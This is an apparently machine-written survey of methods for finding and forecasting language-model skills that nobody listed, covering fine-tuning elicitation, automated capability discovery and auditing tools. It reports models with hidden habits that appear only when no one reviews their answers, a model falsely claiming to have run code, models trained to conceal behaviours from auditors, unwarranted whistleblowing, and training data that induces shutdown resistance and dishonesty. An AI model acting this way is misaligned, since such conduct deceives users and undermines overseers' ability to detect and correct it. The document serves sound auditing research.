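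For example, suppose a model that already has a skill needs 6 bits for the first answer, 3 for the second and 1 for each of the next 98, for a total of 107. If the finished model needs 1 bit per answer, it would need 100 bits for the same number of answers, so the EDL is 107 − 100 = 7 bits. A model that has to learn the skill might also start at 6 bits and end at 1, but improve evenly. It would average 3.5 bits per answer, so its EDL would be 350 − 100 = 250 bits. Both models start and end with the same performance, but the second took in far more information.

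EDL per example also changes differently as the training set grows. In the first case, a thousand examples would still give 7 bits in total, so EDL per example keeps shrinking. When a model has to learn a skill with many parts, EDL per example can rise at first, because the model still predicts badly after training on only a handful of examples.

The best evidence for the measure comes from an experiment that changed what a model knew. After researchers taught it multiplication, a task it previously had to learn from scratch behaved like one it already knew, and took 10 to 100 times less information. When they shuffled the answers at random, the EDL fell to nearly zero, as it should when there is nothing to learn. *Bits That Count* reports the same distinction across several model families and kinds of task. The measure can still fail to separate a skill from its format, so Donoway and colleagues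 advise counting only the bits for the answer itself. It also depends on the training procedure, so the procedure has to stay the same when comparing models.

### Training only a few parameters

Limiting how many parameters training can change also limits how much it can teach a model. In *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models*, Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2025) trained small, randomly chosen sets of a model's parameters and left the rest fixed. Training as few as 10 to 100 parameters closed up to half of the performance gap between the original model and a fully fine-tuned one. Closing 95% of the gap required training thousands to tens of thousands.

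If each parameter takes 32 bits, 100 of them can store at most 3,200 bits, about as much as 400 characters of plain text. That is enough for a short instruction but too little to teach mathematics, so the model must already have contained most of what the improvement required. The argument is weaker for the 95% figure, because 10,000 parameters could store 40,000 characters, enough to teach the model some mathematics.

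Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, use the same idea to look for hidden habits. They trained five pairs of models. In each pair, one model had a bad habit, such as failing to mention an obvious danger, that appeared only when the prompt indicated that nobody would review the answer. The other never had the habit. The researchers could not tell the two apart using ten prompting tricks. They then trained both on open examples of the habit, updating a random 5% of the trainable parameters. In every pair, the model with the hidden habit then showed it more strongly than the other. When they updated too few parameters, neither model learned anything, and when they updated too many, both learned the habit and the difference disappeared.

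Kane and colleagues also tested habits that nobody had planted. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B sometimes claims to have run code that it cannot run, but only a large search had found prompts that cause this. They trained the model separately on examples of these false claims, of angry outbursts, and of recommending hard drugs. The search had not found the last two habits. For each habit, they divided the score after training 5% of the parameters by the score after training all of them. The ratio was 0.64 for the false claims and 0.00 for the other two. Similarly, Google's Gemma 3, which tends to express distress in long conversations, needed fewer trained parameters to learn to do so than two models without that tendency.

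These results concern a model's tendencies rather than its abilities, since any of these models can write an angry reply when asked. The method also missed one model's hidden habit of leaving tasks unfinished, because the model learned that habit poorly with 5% of the parameters. The most revealing percentage varied between experiments, so an evaluator who picks it after seeing the results could mistake noise for a real difference. Kane and colleagues have not yet measured how often the method raises false alarms or misses a habit.

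### Comparing learning curves

Evaluators can use the logic of these experiments to test for by-product skills. The test needs a model suspected of having the skill and a reference model that lacks it but is otherwise as similar as possible. For example, an evaluator might want to know whether a language model can name a chess opening from the first ten moves.

1. Write training examples and a separate set of test questions that nobody could answer by copying the examples.
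2. Find or train the reference model, in this case one whose training data contained no chess.
3. Fine-tune both models on the same examples, with the same number of steps and trainable parameters and the same effort to find good settings.
4. Test both repeatedly during training, and compare the whole curves.
5. Repeat the comparison with a skill that neither model has, such as naming the openings of a newly invented game.

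The following numbers are invented:

| Training examples | Suspect, chess | Reference, chess | Suspect, new game | Reference, new game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12% | 11% | 10% | 10% |
| 1 | 48% | 12% | 12% | 11% |
| 16 | 71% | 19% | 20% | 18% |
| 256 | 74% | 45% | 46% | 44% |
| 4,096 | 76% | 73% | 74% | 73% |

Before training, the models look the same. Training on one example raises the suspect's score by 36 points and the reference's by one, which is strong evidence that the suspect had already learned the openings. After 4,096 examples the reference has almost caught up, so an evaluator who tested only at the end would have learned very little. The results on the new game show that the suspect isn't simply a faster learner.

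If the reference had also jumped to 48% after one example, we would have concluded that the example had probably taught the answer format, or the answer itself, as in noughts and crosses. If both models had improved slowly, we would have found no sign of the skill, but the suspect might still have had it in a form that these examples did not bring out.

The reference model is the hardest part to obtain. Training a large model again without one subject takes a lot of compute, and a filter can miss relevant text. A smaller model is easier to obtain but is a poor substitute. *Scale-Dependent Elicitation of Reasoning in LLMs* found that fine-tuning on 29 written solutions greatly improved the reasoning of a model with 32 billion parameters, while versions with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters gained little or got worse. That could mean only the large model already had the skill, or that larger models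 learn more from the same examples. A comparison on a new skill, as in step 5, would help to distinguish these two explanations.

### Skills that were never hidden

A password-locked model was trained to use a skill and then to withhold it. Nobody suppressed most by-product skills, but the model may never have received a prompt that called for them.

This difference could make by-product skills harder to reveal. Greenblatt and colleagues trained their models to do well when the password was present, so the good answers may have been unusually easy to bring out. The locks may also have been easy to undo, since the researchers added them at the end of training. In another experiment, small networks that had been locked from the start needed two to four times as many examples to unlock as those locked later. That is still a small number of examples, but these networks only applied simple functions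 to short strings of digits.

However, a skill that nobody has suppressed has no lock for fine-tuning to overcome. The original models in the 2025 experiments with 10 to 100 parameters had no password, and a tiny change brought out much of their ability. Nobody planted the false claims and distress in Kane and colleagues' study either. Fine-tuning worked in both cases, which resemble by-product skills more closely than password-locked models do.

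Fine-tuning is less likely to work as a test when a model has the information for a skill but has never connected it to an output. The dog network might represent the dog's position well, but it would have to learn from scratch how to report it. Training would then both reveal the information and teach the network to report it. If learning to report took enough training, it could hide the network's advantage over a reference model. The hide-and-seek agents are a reason for caution, since their long practice at building shelters gave them no advantage on a new shelter-building task.

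If a model improves faster during fine-tuning than a good reference model, that is evidence that it already had the skill. If it doesn't improve faster, that is much weaker evidence that it lacked the skill. The method would fail altogether on a model that resisted training, because its slow learning would look like a missing skill.

Fine-tuning also takes more work per skill than prompting. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* points out that developers can test for many capabilities by prompting a single model trained to help with any request. Fine-tuning requires a separate set of examples and a separate run for each capability, so developers have to suspect a skill before they can test for it.

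## Automated search for skills that nobody listed

Nearly every method so far needs someone to name a skill first. Sparse dictionaries and text descriptions of internal activity are exceptions, though a person still has to recognise a skill in the results. Users of a released model try things that the developer never considered.

### Discovery by users

GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, is the best-known case. In February 2023, Dario Amodei, OpenAI's former vice president of research and a co-founder of Anthropic, told a conference that OpenAI had found unexpected skills while training the model, such as speaking Italian and writing Python. After the release, OpenAI learned from a user's tweet that GPT-3 could also build JavaScript websites. Amodei said that a developer has to "deploy it to a million people" to discover some of a model's skills.

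The remark, often quoted second-hand, comes from *Microsoft's AI chatbot is going off the rails*, a Washington Post report by De Vynck, Lerman and Tiku (2023). The Day, a Connecticut newspaper, reprinted it as *Microsoft's AI chatbot might love you or hate you*. The reporters quote Amodei directly on the million people but paraphrase the part about the three skills, and they don't identify the tweet. The report is good evidence of what Amodei remembered but weaker evidence of what OpenAI knew in 2020. Even by this account, OpenAI had found two of the three skills itself.

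Matuschak (2023) points out in *Emergent capabilities of large foundation models often surprise their creators* that researchers discovered chain-of-thought reasoning long after OpenAI developed GPT-3. Amodei also worried that a company could build a model that is very good at cyberattacks without knowing it. Users who discover a skill that the developer missed can use it, so a developer would want to look for such skills before release.

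### Automated Capability Discovery

Lu, Hu and Clune (2025), in *Automated Capability Discovery via Foundation Model Self-Exploration*, gave the exploring to a language model. One model, the "scientist", invents tasks for another, the "subject", which can be a copy of the same model. An archive stores the tasks. It starts with trivial ones, such as repeating "Hello, world!", and each round then goes as follows:

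1. The scientist receives one earlier task that the subject solved, along with summaries of others, and proposes a new "task family". This is a short Python program containing two tasks, their instructions and a scoring rule.
2. The subject tries the tasks. The scientist gets the results and can revise the family up to five times, to fix errors or change the difficulty.
3. A filter looks up the five most similar families in the archive, and GPT-4o decides whether the new one is "interestingly new". If not, the program discards it.
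4. The subject makes five attempts, writing out its reasoning. Where an answer is easy to check, the Python program scores it. Otherwise a judge, also GPT-4o, decides. The subject needs a success rate of at least 60% to pass.
5. The family enters the archive as a success or a failure, and can appear among the examples in later rounds.

The archive guides the search because the scientist is told to propose something different from the archived examples. Without the archive, a model asked 5,000 times for a test task would probably keep repeating a few ideas.

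Lu and colleagues ran 5,000 rounds with each of three pairs of models from 2024, then grouped similar tasks into clusters:

| Scientist | Subject | New task families | Clusters |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | GPT-4o | 1,330 | 25 |
| GPT-4o | Llama3-8B | 1,395 | 27 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | GPT-4o | 2,873 | 46 |

The first run cost $450, or about 34 cents for each family that passed the filter. Its clusters included Sudoku, debugging, contract drafting and recipes.

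One surprising failure was a three-step sum, in which GPT-4o had to start with 5, add 3, multiply by 2 and subtract 4. It answered 10 instead of 12. A surprising success was a version of Einstein's riddle, which asks the solver to use a list of clues to work out who lives in which of five houses. Lu and colleagues describe it as a new variant with 17 clues that they could not find online. But the version in their appendix has 15 clues, and they match the "zebra puzzle" that *Life International* published in 1962. GPT-4o may well have remembered the answer, so this success is poor evidence of reasoning.

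### How reliable the judge is

Lu and colleagues paid reviewers with experience of language models to check tasks from the first run. The reviewers considered 92.2% of the tasks clear and valid. They also decided whether GPT-4o had succeeded, and the automated judge's scores agreed with their decisions at an F1 of 0.86. F1 combines the share of the judge's accepted answers that the reviewers also accepted with the share of the reviewers' accepted answers that the judge also accepted.

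This figure is hard to interpret without a baseline, because a judge that accepted every answer would also have scored 0.86 by the usual formula (2 × 0.75 / 1.75) if people had accepted 75% of them. The breakdown by difficulty is more informative. As tasks got harder, the success rate fell steeply according to people but hardly changed according to the automated scores. Agreement was also lower on the tasks that people rated "very difficult". The human ratings of such tasks are not fully reliable either, because raters had at most two minutes for each.

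Scores by cluster also suggest that the judge was lenient. GPT-4o succeeded at 100% of the tasks in legal drafting, recipes, metaphors and dialogue, where there is rarely a single right answer, but at 54.8% of those in advanced mathematics. The judge could also be too strict. It rejected 1 and −2.5 as solutions of 2x² + 3x − 5 = 0, although both are correct.

Other errors may come from record-keeping. In one example from the third run, the task requires a cipher made of colour words but GPT-4o's answer uses animals, which Lu and colleagues present as a failure to follow instructions. In another, the question is about the invented language Lojban and the answer is about a different one, Ithkuil, yet this counts as a success. Each family contains two tasks, so the appendix may have paired the question from one with the answer to the other.

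*Discovering Novel LLM Experts via Task-Capability Coevolution* (2026) reuses the prompt from Lu and colleagues but adds a rule that the scoring program must compute the correct answer itself for mathematics and programming tasks. That should remove many of the judge's errors on those tasks, though it can't help with contracts or recipes.

### What the search misses

The search can only cover tasks that the scientist model generates. Lu and colleagues restarted the first search three times with the same scientist, for 500 rounds each, and got similar collections of tasks, which they call a stable "capability signature" of the subject. The topics stayed much the same when they replaced the subject with Llama3-8B, but shifted towards quantum-inspired linguistics, alien languages and art based on synaesthesia when they replaced the scientist with Claude Sonnet 3.5. The signature therefore seems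 to depend on the scientist at least as much as on the subject.

Lu and colleagues recommend using several models as scientists. That would help where the models tend to propose different tests, but less where they all overlook the same skill. Before 2021, for example, little in the published literature would have led any of them to test whether a patient's race can be identified from a chest X-ray.

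The search also has no good measure of importance. The human raters marked about 37% of results as surprising, too many for surprise to be a useful filter. A model's predictions of what people would find surprising were also unreliable, so Lu and colleagues picked the highlights by hand. The novelty filter only compares a task with those already in the archive, so it could keep a new kind of riddle and discard a slightly harder hacking exercise, although success at the exercise might matter much more.

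Finally, each task was a single text question with an answer of at most 1,000 tokens. The scientist's instructions also ruled out using the internet or files. Such a search could not have revealed box surfing in hide-and-seek, or a ten-step exploit that requires running a program and reading the results.

### Choosing what to test next

Even a well-chosen list of skills can be too long to test in full. In *Automated Capability Evaluation of Foundation Models*, Afkanpour, Dige and Tavakoli (2025) try to predict most of the results by testing only a few skills. Their scientist model, o4-mini, divided mathematics into 10 areas and 78 capabilities, such as hypothesis testing and Taylor series, and wrote 8,529 tasks. A second model turned each capability's description into a point on a map, with similar descriptions close together.

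A Gaussian process, a statistical method that fits a smooth surface to scattered measurements, then estimates the subject's score at every point and the uncertainty of each estimate. The program tests the capability that should reduce the total uncertainty most, updates the surface, and repeats. Suppose the subject scores 90% on linear equations and 88% on factoring. The surface would predict a similar score for quadratic equations, so the program would test other capabilities next.

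This saves effort when related skills have similar scores, which Afkanpour and colleagues assume. But a surprising skill may be an exception. If a model were bad at geometry in general but very good at one odd kind of geometry problem, the surface could predict a low score there with little uncertainty, and the program might never test it. Afkanpour and colleagues mention another selection rule that favours points with a high predicted score or high uncertainty. It suits a search for strengths better, but it relies on the same surface.

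They also solved 180 of the tasks by hand and found that the scientist had the right solution for 172. An automated check wrongly rejected 14 of the correct solutions and caught seven of the eight wrong ones. This is a good result for a fully automated process, at least in mathematics.

### Auditing by conversation

Some skills and habits only appear over a longer exchange. Petri, a tool that Anthropic released in October 2025, has an "auditor" model hold a conversation with the model under test. A person writes a short instruction, called a seed, such as one to test how the model reacts to wrongdoing at a company. The auditor then plays the user, invents tools and their results, and can return to an earlier point to try something else. A judge model scores the transcripts for traits such as deception, and people read the most worrying ones.

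In the first trial, Anthropic ran 111 seeds on 14 models. When given broad powers inside a fictional company, several models tried to report the company to outsiders, sometimes even when the supposed wrongdoing was harmless, such as dumping clean water into the ocean. Anthropic suggests that familiar patterns in stories influenced the models. Anthropic had already described whistleblowing in an earlier model, so the audit added detail about a known behavior.

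Petri depends on its seeds much as Automated Capability Discovery depends on its scientist. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) added 70 scenarios. Meridian Labs, the nonprofit that has taken over Petri's development, lists more than 170 in *Inspect Petri*. Anthropic reports that an add-on to the third version lets the auditor use a model's real instructions and surrounding software, which should make a test harder to recognise.

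To measure how much such an audit misses, researchers need models whose hidden behaviours are already known. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery or secret loyalty to a country, and trained each model not to disclose it. An investigator agent questioned each model and then made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour, succeeding if any of them was right.

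| Investigator's tools | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Chat | 35.5% |
| Chat and transcripts from Petri | 30.9% |
| Chat and a second model that writes many varied texts for the target to continue | 58.0% |

When the investigator had to write the texts to be continued itself, it did no better than with chat alone. The gain therefore came from the second model, which supplied a wide range of texts at once. Petri's transcripts helped with some behaviours and hurt with others. With them, the investigator identified excessive deference to users in 41 of 64 attempts, up from 17, but identified a behaviour related to animal welfare in 37, down from 60. Sheshadri and colleagues blame the standard seeds, many of which are about high-stakes sabotage.

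The average of 58.0% also combines very different results from different training methods. The best tool succeeded in over 80% of attempts on models that had learned their behaviour from documents describing it. On models that had learned from examples of the behaviour, the gains over chat were modest, and they largely disappeared after stronger training against confession. Training data rarely includes documents saying that the model has a by-product skill, so the results for models trained on examples are probably the better guide.

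An audit can also fail because the model rarely shows the behaviour being looked for. Kane and colleagues screened 13 smaller AuditBench models before using them. They required each model to show its behaviour on more than half of the prompts meant to trigger it, and clearly more often than the original model did. Seven passed. The success rates above come from larger models, all of which showed their behaviour more strongly than the original.

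These audits looked for tendencies, which may show up in ordinary conversation. An ability can be harder to find because the auditor has to set a task that requires it.

### What an empty search proves

Some regulators now ask developers for open-ended testing, so it matters what follows when a search finds nothing. Suppose a developer draws 300 tasks independently from some source, and the model fails them all. If its true success rate on tasks from that source is p, the chance of 300 failures in a row is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. The highest p that still gives this result at least 5% of the time is

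p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099

The developer can therefore say with 95% confidence that the success rate is below about 1%. For other numbers of tasks, the upper limit is approximately 3 divided by the number of tasks, so 3,000 failures with no successes would put the rate below about 0.1%.

The bound only applies to tasks drawn in the same way, so a result from 300 riddles can't be extended to spreadsheets, nor a result from 300 tasks without tools to the same tasks with tools. A rate below 1% may also be too high to be reassuring. Suppose one user prompt in 100,000 brings out a dangerous skill. A test with 300 such prompts would have only a 0.3% chance of finding it, but about ten of Amodei's million people would find it if each tried one prompt.

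The tasks also have to be independent, but in Automated Capability Discovery each proposal depends on the archive. Afkanpour and colleagues found that many of their tasks for the same capability were alike, and that some referred to earlier ones. If 300 tasks are really 30 tasks in ten nearly identical versions, the bound rises from 1% to about 9.5%. Errors by the judge also weaken the bound. If the judge misses half of the successes, the original 1% doubles to about 2%.

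It is also hard to tell when a search has run long enough. After 5,000 rounds, the filter still accepted about 20% of the scientist's new proposals. Lu and colleagues conclude that they had not fully uncovered GPT-4o's capabilities. But a lenient filter could produce the same figure by accepting minor variations, such as riddles on new topics, which the scientist can always propose.

### Measuring coverage

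A list of skills can at least show which ones researchers have neglected. In *From Isolated Tasks to Structured Capabilities*, Fang, Wo and colleagues (2026) divided the abilities of language models into 14 domains and 91 narrower skills, then used several models to sort 15,934 research papers by the abilities they studied. Language meaning appeared in 22.3% of the papers and reasoning in 21.3%, while six domains appeared in fewer than 2% each. Coverage was also narrow within domains. In ten of the 14, a single skill appeared in at least 90% of the domain's papers.

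A developer could use such a list to direct a scientist model to neglected areas. But Fang and colleagues drew their domains from research on human cognition, so the list is weakest for skills with no human counterpart, such as hiding a photograph's details in a map. The list is also based on paper counts, and a domain with many papers may still have poor tests.

Liu (2026), in *LLM Capability Limits*, proves a bound on what testing can miss that needs no list of skills. Imagine all the situations that a model will meet in use, each making up some share of the total. In each one, the model chooses between two actions with some fixed probability. An evaluator can make m exact measurements and must then predict the model's behaviour everywhere. If p₁, p₂ and so on are the shares of the situations, starting with the most common, the smallest worst-case error that any plan can guarantee is

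error = ½ × (1 − p₁ − p₂ − … − pₘ)

The part in brackets is the share of use left untested when the evaluator measures the m most common situations. The factor of ½ is there because the safest prediction for an untested situation is 50%, which can be wrong by at most 50 percentage points. If four situations make up 50%, 30%, 15% and 5% of use, measuring the first two leaves 20% untested, so the worst-case error is 10 percentage points.

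If no situation ever repeats exactly, as in long conversations, every share is zero and the worst-case error stays at ½ no matter how many measurements the evaluator makes. This is consistent with the 1% bound for 300 failures, because that bound applies to an average over randomly drawn tasks. An evaluator can know that a model succeeds at half of all tasks, for example, without knowing which half.

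Liu's bound is pessimistic because it allows for a model that behaves in completely unrelated ways in two similar situations. Afkanpour and colleagues assume instead that scores change smoothly from one skill to the next. Real models fall somewhere in between. A model with one skill often has related ones, but GPT-4o got the three-step sum wrong even though it could solve much harder problems.

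## Forecasting by-product skills from small models, checkpoints and training data

An automated search needs a finished model, which the developer has already paid to train. Developers could forecast skills earlier, using smaller models, the training data, or checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved partway through training.

A language model's loss, its average error in predicting text, is easy to forecast because it falls along smooth curves, known as scaling laws, as developers add parameters, data and computing power. Individual skills improve less regularly. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) collects cases in which small models did no better than guessing and larger ones suddenly did much better. On a test of short sums such as three-digit addition, versions of GPT-3 scored close to zero until they reached 13 billion parameters.

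Such jumps can mislead experts. The largest GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, did no better than guessing on a test of word meanings, and its developers suggested that a feature of the network's design might be the cause. Google's PaLM, with 540 billion parameters, later passed the test with that feature unchanged.

### How scoring can create a jump

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argue that many jumps come from the way researchers score answers. The arithmetic is the same as for the ten-step exploit described earlier. If a model gets each token right with probability p, and an answer of L tokens counts only if every token is right, then

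accuracy ≈ p^L

The formula treats errors on different tokens as independent, which is only roughly true. For an answer of ten tokens it gives:

| Accuracy per token | Whole answer right | Average number of wrong tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% | 5 |
| 80% | 11% | 2 |
| 90% | 35% | 1 |
| 95% | 60% | 0.5 |

If each row is a larger model, the biggest improvement in per-token accuracy comes first, from 50% to 80%, but it adds only 11 points to the score. Going from 80% to 95% adds 49 points. On a 100-question test, the first model would have a 91% chance of getting none right, so it would seem to lack the skill.

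Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo tested GPT-3 models on multiplication and addition. The jumps in performance disappeared when they counted wrong tokens instead of wrong answers. Using more test questions, they also found that even the smallest models got whole answers right more often than chance. They then produced artificial jumps in image classifiers by giving credit only when a network got several images right in a row.

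Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo found that over 92% of the jumps reported on BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests, occurred under two all-or-nothing scoring rules. This figure needs a baseline too, because if most of the tests used those two rules, most of the jumps would occur under them whatever the cause. It also doesn't mean that 92% of the jumps would vanish under another rule. The researchers say explicitly that they are not ruling out real emergent abilities.

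A smoother score makes forecasting easier, but sometimes only the whole answer matters, as it does for an exploit.

### Jumps that remain

Wei and colleagues had already noted that all-or-nothing scoring can hide gradual progress, but they considered this an incomplete explanation because jumps also occur on multiple-choice tests. For those tests, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replaced accuracy with the Brier score, which adds up the squared errors in the probabilities a model gives to the options. The jumps disappeared on the tasks they examined.

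*Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) objects that a Brier score can improve without the model learning anything about the questions. With four options and right answers spread evenly among them, a model that always puts 100% on option A scores 1.5 on average, while one that always gives each option 25% scores 0.75. The second score is much better, although neither model has used the question.

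A smooth score can also be hard to forecast. Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, traced the difficulty to the probabilities that models give to the wrong answers on multiple-choice questions. If a larger model raises the probability of the right answer from 20% to 30%, but raises that of one wrong answer from 15% to 35%, it now gets the question wrong. On one science test, the probability of the right answer rose reliably with computing power (a correlation above 0.75) for about 90% of questions. When the researchers measured that probability relative to the other options, as a multiple-choice score does, the correlation was that high for only 40% of questions. Switching to the Brier score didn't restore the pattern.

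In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) give better evidence that some transitions are real. They trained 200 small networks at each of several sizes to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit numbers. Networks of the same size differed only in their random starting point, yet at many sizes they split into a group that succeeded and a group that failed. The split remained under a continuous measure of error, so the scoring rule had not created it. As size increased, the share of successful networks rose gradually.

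A forecast should therefore predict the chance that a network of a given size learns the skill. Suppose that chance is 30%, 50% and 70% at three sizes. A developer who trains one network of each size could easily see two failures followed by a success, and conclude that the skill requires the largest size, even though half of the networks at the middle size would have learned it.

The evidence from language models is weaker because training hundreds of them is too expensive. Zhao and colleagues instead reset the last part of a 500-million-parameter model 80 times, retraining it after each reset. The resulting copies also split into two groups on a multiple-choice test, but the split mainly reflected whether they had learned to give a valid answer.

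*U-shaped and Inverted-U Scaling behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wu and Lo, 2024) offers another explanation for scores that stay flat and then rise. On some tests, as small models grow, they first get better at easy questions and worse at hard ones, and then both trends reverse. These changes cancel out, so the total score stays flat until performance on the easy questions begins to improve steadily. Plotting easy and hard questions separately can show changes that the total hides.

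### Fine-tuning small models

*Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (Snell, Wallace and colleagues, 2024) tried to forecast a skill while every available model still scored at chance. Fine-tuning weak models on the task made scores rise above chance at a lower level of general capability than prompting did, and more fine-tuning data lowered that level further. Researchers can use this pattern to estimate how capable a model must be before it shows the skill with an ordinary prompt.

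They measure a model's strength by its loss L. For each amount of fine-tuning data D, performance stays flat until the loss falls below a threshold E, then rises in a straight line:

performance = A × max(E(D) − L, 0) + B

B is the score from guessing and A is the slope. The threshold follows another curve, E(D) = k × (log D)^α + C. The researchers fit this curve to the results and extend it down to the handful of examples in an ordinary prompt.

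Suppose, for illustration, that the skill appears at a loss of 2.2 after fine-tuning on 4,096 examples, 2.1 after 1,024 and 2.0 after 256. Each fourfold cut in data lowers the threshold by 0.1. Three more cuts would leave four examples, so the forecast is that a model prompted with four examples will show the skill once its loss falls below 1.7.

Snell and colleagues tested the method on OpenLLaMA, a family of open models. They fitted the curves to checkpoints of the 3-billion-parameter version, then compared the forecasts with the 7- and 13-billion versions. All four forecasts were within 0.1 of the true loss threshold, the limit they had set for success. They then left out the stronger checkpoints to see how early the method still worked:

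| Test | Extra training compute before the skill appeared |
|---|---|
| MMLU (exam questions) | 4.3 times |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 3.9 times |
| CoLA (grammatical sentences) | 2.3 times |
| CommonsenseQA | 1.9 times |

Forecasts from weaker checkpoints than these failed, some badly. On GSM8K, one forecast failed even though an earlier one had succeeded, so the 3.9 may be partly luck. OpenAI had forecast some of GPT-4's abilities from models with a thousandth of its training compute, but the smaller models already showed those abilities.

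The largest LLaMA 2 model, with 70 billion parameters, solved 0.16% of APPS, a set of hard programming problems. Snell and colleagues predicted that the skill would appear at about 325 billion parameters, with a range from 250 to 500 billion. The forecast remains untested because no LLaMA 2 model is that large.

Fine-tuning a finished model may reveal a skill or teach it, and Snell and colleagues don't know which their fine-tuning does. The distinction matters less for a forecast, which only needs the threshold to move in a regular way. A bigger limitation is that someone has to name the skill first, as with fine-tuning tests of finished models.

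Later work has added other ways to extrapolate. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) describes PassUntil, which measures very small chances of success precisely enough to make forecasts from small models. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, cite a finding that as few as 39% of tasks improve reliably with scale. Better scoring reduces this irregularity but doesn't eliminate it.

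Lourie and colleagues also show that small models can mislead when they are poorly tuned. They trained models of 4 to 34 million parameters with many combinations of settings, such as the learning rate. They found no usable scaling law when they took the best of 4 or 16 combinations at each size, but found an accurate one when they took the best of 256. The larger search helped because good settings are rare for small models. At 4 million parameters, 7.9% of combinations came close to the best possible loss, compared with 28.1% at 134 million. A skill that seems to appear suddenly in a larger model may therefore be one that a smaller model could have learned with better tuning. Lourie and colleagues warn that even with good tuning, small errors grow when researchers extend a curve to much larger models.

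### Testing checkpoints

Checkpoints allow forecasts about the same model later in its training. In *Emergence of Hidden Capabilities*, Park, Okawa and colleagues (2024) trained small image generators on pictures of large red, large blue and small red circles. They asked for small blue circles, which the training data did not contain, so the generators had to combine colour and size in a new way.

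The researchers tested each checkpoint with an ordinary request and with two interventions. One intervention added the pattern for "blue" to the generator's features. The other exaggerated the request, for example by asking for a stronger blue than the training pictures contained. With either intervention, all five generators drew small blue circles after about 6,000 training steps. With ordinary requests, some did so only after about 8,000 steps, and others never did.

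Adding "blue" to the features was not enough on its own to produce the new circles. The same interventions failed on earlier checkpoints, so something in the generator had to change first. In another experiment, Park and colleagues took the part that processes requests from a fully trained generator and put it into earlier checkpoints. The combined generators could draw the new circles starting at about the point in training when the interventions began to work. Later training apparently taught the generator mainly to connect the request to a skill it already had.

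The researchers saw a similar gap with photographs of celebrities. The training data had no women in hats. Ordinary requests failed to produce any within 2 million training steps, but changing the features began to produce them at around 500,000. The generator therefore had the skill long before ordinary requests could bring it out. Most of the evidence comes from coloured shapes, however, and the researchers knew which concepts to combine. With a large language model, they would first have to guess the skill and find the features to change.

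In *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, Howe (2026) reads features without changing them to try to predict exactly when a model will learn to continue a repeated sequence by looking up what followed last time. Small language models usually learn this skill soon after they develop an attention head that links each token to the one before. Howe trained 30 two-layer networks that differed only in their random starting points, and set off an alarm when this head became strong enough.

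The alarm came a median of 975 steps before the skill, or about 15% of the training run, and the networks set off the alarm in nearly the same order as they learned the skill (a correlation of 0.977). A rule based on the loss ranked the networks equally well but gave only 50 steps of warning. Howe then fixed the rule before applying it to new networks. The predicted 300-step range contained the moment the skill appeared in all ten networks with a wider design and in nine of ten trained on a different artificial language.

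A forecasting method also shouldn't predict skills that never appear. Howe trained ten networks that could not learn to copy because their data had no repetition, and the alarm did not go off for any of them. But in a language where looking at the previous token was useful for other reasons, it went off for all ten networks that could not learn the skill. Requiring a slight improvement in copying as well as a previous-token head removed these false alarms. Researchers had studied copying for years and knew what comes before it, but with an unexpected skill, nobody would know which head to watch.

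### Reading the training data

Developers could also read the training data and ask what else it might teach. The effects can have little to do with the data's subject. Researchers have found that training on code with security flaws can make a model behave badly in general, and that training on outdated bird names can make it answer as if it were the nineteenth century. A collection of business examples used to train Claude Opus 4.7 increased the model's dishonesty, which was discovered only after the model's release.

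In *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*, Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026) set out to make thousands of such cases. They chose eight behaviours, including acting distressed, resisting shutdown and speaking as if from the nineteenth century. For each, they looked for sets of about 150 ordinary-looking questions and answers that would cause the behaviour without making it easy to predict.

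In one of their four methods, a language model writes a short description of a possible dataset and another model writes the examples. The researchers fine-tune a small model, Qwen3-1.7B, on the examples and measure how often it shows the behaviour. Other models judge whether the data looks natural and whether its effect is easy to guess. The researchers keep the best descriptions, have a model make small changes to them, and repeat the cycle.

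A search of this kind can favour results that its judge models score wrongly, so Ye and colleagues rescored the results with stronger models not used in the search. Of 9,119 candidates, 6,575 still made the behaviour more common than before training. One contains everyday questions unrelated to distress, but a model trained on it apologises repeatedly when criticised.

To test whether the effects are predictable, they gave each dataset to language models acting as auditors, which had to predict the behaviour without being told what it was. In the open-ended test, Claude Opus 4.8 listed four possible side effects, and a separate judge compared them with the real one. None of the four matched for 19% of the datasets. In the multiple-choice test, three versions of GPT-5.6 each picked from the eight behaviours, and all three were wrong for 20% of the datasets.

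These miss rates don't apply to ordinary training data, because the search favoured datasets whose effects were hard to guess. The auditors also had an advantage over a developer, because they knew that every dataset had a side effect and, in the multiple-choice version, that it was one of eight options.

Ye and colleagues also asked machine learning researchers to predict the effects of 64 datasets. The 21 who passed an attention check were right 63% of the time, and the best language model was right 86% of the time. Random guessing would have scored 50%, because many datasets caused several of the eight behaviours and any of them counted as correct.

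That comparison somewhat overstates the model's ability. About 67% of the datasets made models more likely to resist shutdown, so an auditor who gave that answer every time would have scored higher than the human researchers without reading the data. When the model missed the intended behaviour, it often gave that answer. Counting only the intended behaviour, the model was right 57% of the time and the researchers 21%, compared with 12.5% for guessing. The model was therefore much better at reading the data, but it still missed the intended behaviour in about 43% of cases.

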